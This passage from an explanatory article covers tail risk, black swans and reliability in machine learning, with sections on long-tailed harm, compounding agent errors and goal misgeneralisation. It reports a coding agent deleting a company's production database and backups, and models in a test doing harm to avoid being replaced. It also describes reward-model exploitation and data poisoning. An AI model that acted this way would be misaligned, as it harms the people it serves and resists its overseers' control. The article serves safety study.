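# Tail risk and black swan events in machine learning: why reliability in rare situations matters for safety

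## What are tail risk and black swan events in machine learning?

In machine learning, people build software by fitting a mathematical model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. These models sort images, forecast the weather, drive cars and write code, and they do well on most inputs. Tail risk is the share of a system's expected harm that comes from rare, severe events. A black swan is, more narrowly, a high-impact event that the people or system involved did not anticipate and that seems explicable only afterwards. Both terms came to machine learning from statistics and finance. Writers on AI often treat them as synonyms, but they call for different remedies.

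### Thin and long tails

A probability distribution describes how often a quantity takes each of its possible values, and its tail covers the rarest, most extreme values. In a thin-tailed distribution, extreme values are too rare to have much effect on totals or averages. In a long-tailed distribution (also called heavy-tailed or fat-tailed), they are common enough to dominate both. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) illustrates the difference with body weight and wealth. Nobody weighs more than ten average adults, but one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined.

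The usual model of a thin tail is the normal distribution, or bell curve, whose spread statisticians measure in standard deviations. The usual model of a long tail is the Pareto distribution. If its minimum is 1 and its exponent is $\alpha$, the chance that a value exceeds $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = x^{-\alpha}$$

Under a power law with an exponent of 2, values above 10 occur 1% of the time and values above 100 occur 0.01% of the time. Doubling the threshold divides the chance of exceeding it by four, however high it already is. In a normal distribution, the chance falls much faster. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* that a value more than three standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 741 draws, and a value more than six above it about once in a billion.

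| Threshold *k* | Normal variable: more than *k* standard deviations above the mean | Pareto variable (exponent 2, minimum 1): above *k* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 9 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 25 |
| 10 | 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ | 1 in 100 |
| 25 | 1 in 3.3 × 10¹³⁷ | 1 in 625 |

The two columns use different units, so the useful comparison is how fast each one grows. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, makes a fairer comparison at a single threshold between the normal distribution and a bell-shaped power law of the same scale, Student's t with exponent 2. Under the power law, a move of ten units has a 1 in 203 chance.

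Assuming the wrong distribution can make extreme losses seem almost impossible. In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs explained a fund's losses by "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If daily losses followed a normal distribution, one such day would come about once in 10¹³⁵ years, and Dowd and colleagues doubted that the bank had been so unlucky. They dismiss long tails in a footnote, on the ground that shifting the decimal point a hundred places would make no practical difference. But a long tail can shift it much further. Under Student's t with exponent 2, a 25-unit move comes about once in 1,250 trading days, or five years. That exponent may give too heavy a tail for a real fund, but a poor model is still a far more likely explanation for the losses than chance.

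Long tails also change how a disaster comes about. A large total comes from many moderate contributions when the distribution is thin-tailed, but from one enormous contribution when it is long-tailed. Taleb points out that if two randomly chosen people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each, but if their combined wealth is $36 million, the most likely split is roughly $35,999,000 and $1,000. AI Safety Book's *Tail Events and Black Swans* applies this contrast to physical harms. A shark cannot attack many people at once, so the worst attacks make up little of the total, whereas fire spreads from tree to tree, so a few wildfires may account for most of the forest lost.

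A long-tailed process is mostly calmer than a normal one, but its extremes are larger. About 68% of normal values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and Taleb puts the figure at 75 to 95% when the tails are as fat as those in financial markets. The largest 1% of values make up 10% of the total in a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, and about 59% with exponent 1.13, which Taleb associates with the "80/20" rule. If the values are the harms from successive accidents, those percentages are the tail risk. In the 80/20 case, about 92% of observations also fall below the true average, so a short record of accidents will usually understate the average harm.

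Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require over a stated period and under stated conditions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute's framework for managing AI risk, uses a nearly identical definition taken from international standards. A reliability figure counts every failure equally, whether it costs a few cents or kills somebody, and it holds only for the stated conditions. A system can therefore be highly reliable and still carry a large tail risk.

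### What counts as a black swan

Europeans assumed all swans were white until explorers found black ones in Australia. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader, used this example as the basis for a theory of surprising events in his book *The Black Swan* (2007). The prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, gives three criteria for a black swan event. It is an outlier, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. And after it happens, people make up explanations that make it seem predictable.

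Whether an event is an outlier depends on whose past experience it is judged against. Taleb says that a black swan is "not an objective phenomenon". The attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, also defines the term relative to what someone knows. His definition covers events that nobody had conceived of, events that others knew about but the people concerned did not, and events that people had judged too improbable to happen.

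The middle case is common in machine learning. A model's "expectations" are whatever its training data made probable, and those data may contain nothing like a situation that any of its designers could easily have described.

A rare hazard is not a black swan for people who know about it. Pandemics are the standard example. The Conversation's *Coronavirus is significant, but is it a true black swan event?* puts the chance of a pandemic at more than one in four over 30 years and almost 40% over 50, or about 1% a year, the same as a hundred-year flood. Taleb called COVID-19 a white swan, meaning a high-impact event that was certain to happen eventually.

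Barth and Schreft (2025), in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, distinguish tail events from black swans. Calling something a tail event requires a probability distribution, and so a roughly correct model of what causes the event, whereas a black swan shows that the model was wrong. Taleb's definition of a black swan depends on the observer. Barth and Schreft want one that doesn't vary from person to person, so they define black swans as events outside all human experience. Their examples include COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis, which fit this definition poorly because pandemics and financial crises had happened before. Taleb's definition also suits machine learning better, because a model's experience is its data set, which differs from every other observer's experience.

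Whether people call an event a tail risk or a black swan affects how they prepare for it. Barth and Schreft argue that prediction and risk management make sense for events with known odds. For events nobody has conceived of, they recommend resilience, the ability to take a shock and keep working. Writing about AI often blurs the two kinds of event. For example, *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) equates black swans with catastrophic tail events in general. People also disagree about whether anyone can estimate the odds of an unforeseen event at all.

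### Why training on averages neglects rare cases

To train a model, engineers need a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong the model's output is on one example. They then adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce the average loss over a large sample:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $f(x_i)$ is the model's output, $y_i$ is the right answer and $\ell$ is the loss. Training a language model starts the same way, with the next piece of text as the right answer.

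Averaging the loss over all training examples gives rare cases little weight. Suppose a model is trained on a million road images, of which 100 show a stop sign in an odd setting. Its loss is 0.1 on each ordinary image and 5 on each odd one. Getting every odd image perfectly right would lower the average loss of about 0.1 by only 0.0005, while a 1% reduction in the loss on ordinary images would lower it by twice as much. Training also uses small batches, and a batch of 256 images would include an odd one only about 2.5% of the time, so nearly every update to the model would be computed without any odd images.

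A large network can still fit all hundred odd images if it passes over the data enough times. But a hundred examples, perhaps each odd in its own way, do little to determine what the model will do with the next oddity. Situations missing from the sample contribute nothing to the average loss, so the model's behaviour in them depends on how well it generalises from other cases. The ordinary loss also measures error rather than harm, so it penalises misjudging a sign at a busy junction no more than misjudging one in an empty car park. Engineers can train on other objectives that give more weight to rare cases or to cases where mistakes do more harm, with mixed results.

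Average test scores can also hide rare failures. A model that failed on all hundred of the unusual images and on nothing else would score 99.99%. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, make the broader point that developers train and test these systems on individual cases, which is a weak way to find out how completely a system covers its task.

### Three sources of unusual inputs

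An input can be unusual for different reasons, and the reason largely decides what will help.

Some inputs are rare but still come from the distribution the engineers expected. A stop sign half hidden by a branch turns up occasionally on ordinary roads, so ten times as much driving data will contain roughly ten times as many such signs. Collecting more data works for these inputs, but it is slow, and it gets slower as the cases get rarer.

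Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. A self-driving car trained in a dry city may later have to drive in snow, or a town may replace its painted signs with electronic ones. More data from the old source will not help much, because that source does not produce the new inputs. A failure rate measured before the change also does not carry over to the new conditions.

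Adversaries can also choose inputs to make a model fail. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an attacker who rotates a copyrighted image, or distorts it in some new way, until detection software misses it. Rarity in ordinary use offers no protection, because an attacker who finds a flaw that would otherwise appear once in a billion inputs may be able to trigger it on every attempt.

NIST's vocabulary roughly follows these distinctions. Reliability covers the conditions of expected use, robustness covers a wider range of circumstances that includes unanticipated uses, and security covers attacks. The boundaries are not clear-cut. For example, an electronic stop sign is a rare input while a few towns have one, but a distribution shift once the whole country switches over. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss adversaries and black swans in separate sections, but suggest that hardening a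 system against worst-case attacks may also help it survive accidents.

### Stop signs and the 2021 research agenda

The stop sign illustrates a long tail well because the basic concept is so simple. Signs may be tilted, partly covered or displayed on an LED panel, and a driver must still obey them. A driver should ignore other signs that look perfectly normal, such as one that a traffic officer is holding upside down, one on an open gate or a raised toll-booth arm, or one printed on a shirt or the side of a bus. Sharper vision helps a system detect a partly covered sign, but a system can correctly identify the sign on a shirt and still be wrong to brake. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues observed that petabytes of driving data had not made models robust to such scenes. By Taleb's criteria, none of these scenes is a black swan for the engineers, who can list them, though any of them may be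 unexpected for a particular model.

Automated systems can also cause extreme events. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading programs overreacted to odd market conditions and then to one another, wiping about a trillion dollars off share values within minutes. Hendrycks and colleagues expect more such events as systems become more connected. They want machine learning systems to handle extreme events better than humans do, since groups of people coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19.

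They therefore proposed that researchers build benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) from extreme and novel situations, including ones that people find difficult, and favour "wild" shifts that cause large drops in accuracy over mild ones. Simulated data could supply events too rare to collect. They also wanted research to go beyond image classification and study competent errors, in which a system keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong goal. In their example, a digital assistant knows how to pay for a flight but books the wrong destination. For systems that act over time, they proposed simulated environments with shocks that permanently change what follows and feedback loops in which the system's outputs alter its surroundings.

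The name "black swan" does not quite fit this programme. A benchmark can contain only what its makers imagined, and their own summary lists "once-in-a-century events" under that heading, which implies a known frequency. A good benchmark score is indirect evidence of how a model will handle events nobody anticipated. That evidence is stronger if the test problems differ greatly from the training data and from each other.

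Adaptation is the part of the agenda that comes closest to Taleb's problem. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that models will have to keep learning from new experience while in use, because designers cannot anticipate everything during training. This gives adversaries another way to attack a system, by feeding it misleading data to learn from, and the agenda also includes research on defences against such poisoning.

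## Why is a system that almost always works not yet a safe one?

A system that gets nearly every case right can do more harm than one that often makes mistakes, because expected harm depends on how bad failures are as well as how often they happen. The severity of failures can have a long tail, meaning that a few failures are far worse than the rest. With heavy use, even rare failures happen regularly. And some harms can't be undone, so there is no chance to learn from the failure and try again.

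### Frequency and severity

The expected cost of using a system once is the sum, over every kind of failure, of its probability times its cost:

$$E[C] = \sum_i p_i c_i$$

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) adapt the formula banks use for loans, which multiplies the chance of default by the share of the loan lost and by the size of the loan. For an AI system, they multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", meaning how much of the world it reaches.

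Suppose a company must choose between two systems with the following failure rates.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor failures, cost 1 each | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Catastrophic failures, cost 100,000 each | none | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected cost per use | 0.01 | 0.101 |
| Expected cost over a million uses | 10,000 | 101,000 |

B fails about a tenth as often as A, but its expected harm is about ten times as high. Minor failures contribute 0.001 to B's expected harm and catastrophic failures contribute 0.1, so tail risk makes up 99% of the total. B's expected harm would match A's only if catastrophic failure had a probability of one in 11 million.

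An ordinary test would probably wrongly rank B above A. Over 10,000 test cases, A would fail about 100 times and B about 10 times, with only a 1% chance of seeing B's catastrophic failure. Even after a million uses, there is a 37% chance that this failure has never happened, in which case B's losses will total about 1,000 and A's about 10,000.

The result depends on the figure of 100,000. If B's worst failure did 1,000 units of harm instead, B's expected harm would be 0.002 and it would be the better choice. So the argument needs evidence that real systems' failures vary this much in severity.

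Some of that evidence comes from ordinary software. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) finds that fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80% of the money lost to theft and other causes in blockchain-based financial programs. The paper also fits a power law to the losses, but its goodness-of-fit test has a very low p-value, which would normally count against the fit. The evidence that losses are concentrated in a few incidents is therefore stronger than the evidence that they follow a power law.

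In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 factual questions to 21 language models and scored the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (outright fabrication). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong. But in the upper part of the scale, each extra point of severity made errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and about 13 times rarer for Ministral. Using other language models as judges, Wang found that 31 of the 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly differed in how quickly errors became rarer as severity rose. The paper's headline figure of 85 pairs uses human scores, but the human raters covered only 15 of the models and about 35 answers from each, which is very few for estimating a tail. A scale that stops at 4 also can't show how large the worst losses of money or life could be. Still, the study shows that real models can differ in ways their error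 rates don't capture.

### Many uses

If each use of a system fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ uses is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a system fails once in a million uses on average, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over a million uses and 95% over three million. The operators of a service that handles a million requests a day should expect about one such failure a day, and would be wrong to treat it as a freak event.

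Developers rarely test a system on the scale at which it will be used. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify claiming that an AI system is safe, points out that far more cars are on the road than manufacturers ever stress-test, so simple statistical estimates of reliability are not enough. It proposes fault tolerance, meaning that a disaster would require many individual AI systems to misbehave at once.

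### Many steps

The same arithmetic applies within a single task. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, often over many steps. If a task has $N$ necessary steps and the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, it completes the task with probability $p^N$.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
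| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

At 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to tests by the evaluation organisation METR, which measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. He found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human work fitted the results about as well as METR's own, more complex curve. An agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and the length it can manage with success rate $q$ is

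$$T_q = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

The formula predicts that a model will succeed 99% of the time on tasks about one seventieth as long as its half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in those early tests, had a half-life of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts 99% success only on tasks shorter than a minute. The formula is approximate, since it predicts 19 minutes for 80% success and METR measured 15.

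Real agents can do worse or better than this arithmetic predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of different lengths. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 22% of long tasks, below the 33% expected if errors were independent. The paper's explanation is that agents tend to stick with a wrong assumption once they make it. But the average success rate across all ten models fell from 76% on short tasks to about 50% on long ones, while the same formula predicts about 34%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors a useful null model, not a confirmed law. It suggests that long runs tend either to go fine or to go badly off course, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which.

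Checking each step can also make a long task much more likely to succeed. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system solved a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle in over a million steps without a mistake by sampling several answers at every step and taking a vote. Voting worked because each step was small and had a definite right answer, and because wrong answers to the same step seldom matched. Few tasks outside puzzles can be divided into steps like these.

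### Harm that cannot be undone

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts chatbots with agents. A user can notice and ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, and nothing else has changed, but an agent with tools can turn the same mistake into a permanent change in the world.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case. A coding agent was working on a routine task for the company PocketOS, using an access token meant for managing web domains. The token also allowed it to delete live data. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the company's production database and all the backups stored with it.

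Averaging sets a loss like this against many small gains. That makes sense for a company with thousands of customers and good insurance, but not for one that the loss would put out of business. Within their own model, Nagaraj and Lee prove the stronger result that only preventing irreversible harm, not detecting it or trying to reverse it, can reduce the tail risk to an acceptable level. The proof assumes that no review can catch the action before it takes effect. That assumption fails at a bank that holds large payments until a person approves them, although the hold is itself a form of prevention.

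### Hendrycks's claim about reliability

Dan Hendrycks, lead author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, concluded in 2021 that "it's hard to be safe without high reliability." He was writing in issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. He added that AI systems might still lack high reliability even when they are superhuman in important respects. His example was reading the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, a task researchers regard as solved. Programs read typical digits almost perfectly, but at the time none was reliable on atypical ones.

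The claim has exceptions. An unreliable film recommender does little harm, and a machine that fails by switching itself off may be useless but safe. High reliability isn't sufficient either, because a system can reliably do the wrong thing. The claim is most convincing for systems with the power to do great damage, and even then the reliability that matters is reliability against severe failures. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, count the nines of a success rate $p$ as

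$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

By this count System A has two nines and System B almost exactly three, yet B is the more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Mazeika extend the argument to existential risks, meaning risks that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. They describe the risk from a hazard as

$$\text{Risk} = \frac{\text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}}{\text{Ability to cope}}$$

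A chemical plant's owners can reduce the hazard by using safer chemicals, the exposure by building far from towns, and the vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, and the formula would make the risk unlimited because it divides by that ability. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation notional, and it can't be taken literally here, since every existential risk would then be infinite and nobody could say which was worse.

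Their calculation about nines is more useful. For most products, improving reliability beyond a certain level is hardly worth the money. They argue that this doesn't hold for existential risks, because people cannot tolerate even one such catastrophe. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is 1% every year. The average wait is then 100 years, and the chance of getting through a century is 37%, just as for the agent with 100 steps. One more nine lowers the yearly chance to 0.1%, which makes the average wait 1,000 years and the chance of surviving the century 90%.

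This calculation assumes that AI is the only source of risk. If other dangers add a further 1% a year, cutting the AI risk from 0.1% to 0.01% lengthens the average wait for a catastrophe only from 91 years to 99. The nines in the calculation also measure the chance of getting through a year without catastrophe, and nobody knows how much an extra nine on a benchmark would raise that chance.

Hendrycks warns that unreliability could lead to catastrophe in systems that pursue goals. In a novel or extreme situation, such a system could start working hard towards the wrong objective, and a sufficiently powerful one could do so on a scale that threatens humanity. This is a conjecture about future systems, and the case for caution with present ones doesn't depend on it, because that case rests on the argument about expected harm.

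### Is human performance the right standard?

A common and strong objection is that people make mistakes too, so a machine only needs to make fewer. If a system causes less harm than the people it would replace, counting severe harm as well as minor, then waiting until it is perfect to use it makes people worse off.

Hendrycks and colleagues would hold systems to a higher standard than human performance, because people have coped so badly with past crises. That record supports wanting better systems, but it is a weak reason to prefer people to a machine that does slightly better.

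Copies of one model can all fail at once, which people rarely do. If 1,000 clerks each make a serious mistake on one day in 1,000, independently of one another, their employer sees about one mistake a day and almost never more than ten. If the employer replaces them with 1,000 copies of one model, all of which make the same mistake under conditions that arise on one day in 1,000, the average is still one mistake a day. But the mistakes come a thousand at a time, roughly every three years. The employer could easily correct ten mistakes in a day but might not survive a thousand.

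Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that adding more agents built on the same model does not dilute this shared risk, though the numbers in their examples are only illustrative. Such sharing exists in practice, since three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026). A fair comparison is therefore between a whole workforce and a whole fleet of systems, including their worst days, and a lower error rate per decision is not enough to decide it.

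### Does recovery matter more than frequency?

Another objection is that most failures are recoverable, so engineers should worry less about preventing errors and more about correcting them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use a simple model to show how much recovery can help. At each step, a healthy run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 10% of runs are still active after 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% are still active.

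Most of what agents currently do also seems to be reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed almost a million actions by agents built on the company's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The company's own model made these classifications, and nearly half the actions came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. Even so, 0.8% of a million is about 8,000 actions that appeared irreversible, and Anthropic warns that reassuring averages can hide riskier deployments.

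Recovery requires someone to notice the error, have time to act and have a way to repair the damage. Wang, Zhu and colleagues classified 695 incidents involving AI agents, among which they count chatbots. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed the error before it had effects. In 60, people could see it but had no time to intervene. In 42, an attempt to stop the system or take over failed, and in another 42, there was no effective repair. Successful recoveries rarely reach incident databases, so these figures show how recovery fails but can't tell us how often it does.

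The same limit applies to the 95 failed agent runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, which a language model annotated. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. Agents often responded to trouble by changing their next action without correcting the mistaken belief behind it. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or the instructions, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

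Undoing an action can also come too late or cause new damage. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts agent actions into five classes of reversibility, notes that an action can seriously hurt people before anyone compensates them, and that restoring an old copy of a file can erase a colleague's later work. The objection is right about ordinary errors, for which better recovery may be the easiest improvement. But recovery doesn't help with the small class of failures that account for most of the expected harm because nobody can reverse them.

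### Will reliability arrive with capability?

If limited ability causes failures, better models should remove them. Ord's model partly supports this. METR found that the half-life of the best agents doubled every seven months, and at that pace each extra nine of reliability on a fixed task takes about two more years. Trout and colleagues put the more recent doubling time at about four months, which would shorten the time per nine to 13 months.

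But people don't keep giving agents the same tasks. If they always assign tasks of the length at which an agent succeeds 90% of the time, one in ten will fail however good the agents become, and the failed tasks will get longer and probably more consequential. In a 2022 post on open problems in AI safety, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made the related point that higher accuracy on typical inputs does not necessarily bring robustness on unusual ones.

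Incidents per use seem to be falling, but Trout and colleagues say that capability is improving faster than reliability and that the worst incidents are getting worse, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Several of the authors work for insurers, which have a commercial interest in the subject. Wider use could also explain part of why the worst incidents are getting worse. If severity follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, a hundred times as many incidents will typically make the worst one ten times as bad, even if the systems are no more dangerous.

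## How can an unusual situation lead a system to pursue the wrong objective?

When a system meets a situation its designers did not prepare it for, it may stop working, or it may make a competent error, in which it remains capable but pursues the wrong objective. Competent errors can arise in at least three ways. The training data may fit two goals equally well. Hard optimisation of a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want, may push it to values where it no longer tracks the real aim. Several systems may also react to one another until the signals they rely on lose their usual meaning.

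### Breakdowns and competent errors

The clearest experiments on competent errors come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise its reward, a number that designers attach to the outcomes they want. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish agents that do nothing sensible in new surroundings from agents that capably pursue a goal other than the reward. They call the second failure "goal misgeneralisation". An incapable agent can cause accidents, but a capable one can also steer towards bad outcomes that would hardly ever happen by accident.

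It takes some care to show that an agent has a wrong goal and isn't merely broken. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes through a new environment:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

In the left-hand sum, $R$ ranges over possible goals, $\eta(R)$ is the prior weight of each goal, and $p(\tau\mid R)$ is the probability that a system pursuing that goal would take the path $\tau$. In the right-hand sum, $d$ ranges over fixed rules that map each observation to an action without regard to any goal. An agent has misgeneralised if it earns little reward and the left-hand sum is larger than the right-hand sum.

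Researchers tested the definition on simulated paths in a 20-by-20 grid. A path to the goal's former location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while a random path from an unfamiliar starting square had a probability of about 7%. The calculation soon becomes impossible for larger systems, so researchers need simpler checks. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores agents on the suspected wrong goal, which was never used in their training. An agent that does badly on the real goal and well on the suspected one has probably pursued the wrong goal competently.

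### Two goals that agree in training

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, all with the coin at the far right-hand end. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the coin. The researchers then tested it on levels where the coin was placed at random somewhere the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the hazards, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

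A success rate can make this failure look like partial success, because any agent that crosses a level will often run into the coin by accident. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same amount on all 100,000 levels, so training could not favour one over the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and gives a more important example. If engineers train a system to label computer code, and all their labels are correct, the system may learn to give either the correct label or the label an engineer would give. Its behaviour will be the same either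 way until it meets code designed to fool the engineer.

Goal misgeneralisation differs from goal misspecification, in which the designers reward the wrong thing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can happen to the same system.

"Go right" was the researchers' guess at what the agent had learned, but "go to the wall at the end" would have fitted the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time. However, the part of the system that estimates future reward rated positions next to the wall most highly, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The part that chooses actions had therefore learned to go right, while the part that estimates reward had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned the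 intended goal of reaching the coin.

More variety in training can prevent the error. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each level learned to find it anywhere. But in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had to find cheese in the upper right corner kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

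This remedy requires designers to know which feature to vary. The original CoinRun levels differed in almost every respect except the coin's position, so another 100,000 of the same kind would not have helped.

It is also hard to predict which goal an agent will pick up. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in similar mazes, where shape usually mattered more than colour. (Neither choice is wrong in itself. The training data left the matter open.)

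Brown and Young's larger experiment shows that such behaviour can follow a consistent pattern. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, 96 of them on one object and then on another. They then gave each agent 276 different pairs of objects, most of which it had never had to choose between. In about 90% of the pairs held back for checking, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one the agent would reach more often. This suggests the agents had not broken down, since their choices would then have followed no pattern. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, even when the second goal was unrelated to them. An agent's behaviour in a new situation can therefore depend on an earlier stage of training that its developers thought they had replaced.

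### The same ambiguity in language models

Developers usually train a language model on a vast body of text and then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples of good behaviour. Those examples can fit more than one set of values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by fine-tuning two copies of a small model on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, one copy had trained on documents that explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

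Li and colleagues used the same method on a more serious problem. In their test, each model acted as a company's email agent, came across information that the company might replace it, and had an opportunity to prevent this by doing harm. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations that included no situations like this. Training on explanatory documents before the examples cut the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning without the documents, on examples that included written reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

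The effect may not last through heavier training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar experiment, using different documents, in which the effects tended to disappear after the model also trained on reasoning. In realistic tests, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored much the same as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. Li and colleagues also saw a hint of this when one of their models, given enough fine-tuning examples that included reasoning, did about as well without the documents.

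Models can also generalize too broadly from narrow fine-tuning. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding that models fine-tuned to write insecure code became severely misaligned in general. However, a language model's learned goal is harder to identify than that of a game agent that either turns towards a coin or doesn't.

### Proxy objectives at extreme values

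In CoinRun, a person created the unusual situation by moving the coin, but an optimising system can also create one itself. It searches for whatever scores highest on its proxy objective, and the highest scores may come from situations far outside ordinary experience.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains four versions of it, following a 2018 classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the mildest, regressional Goodhart, the proxy is imperfect. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get good players, but not the best ones. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy and the goal were related. The very tallest people are often that tall because of a growth disorder that makes running difficult, so a coach who could choose anyone in the world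 would do worse by insisting on the tallest. The change can be abrupt, which makes it hard to foresee from ordinary cases.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on how the gap between the measure and the true goal is distributed. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Harm is more likely when the distribution of the gap has a long tail.

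### Long-tailed reward error under a KL penalty

Language models offer a practical case. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then train the language model to earn high predicted ratings. The reward model is a proxy objective, and it makes mistakes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write its score as

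$$U = V + X$$

where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the error.

To stop the language model from exploiting these errors, developers usually penalise it for moving far from the model they started with. They measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P(x)$ is the probability that the new model gives answer $x$, and $Q(x)$ is the probability that the original model would, then

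$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows when the new model often gives answers that the original would rarely have given. Training then maximises the average of $U$ minus a constant $\beta$ times the divergence. This is meant to keep the new model close to the original, so that its answers stay in the range where the reward model is accurate.

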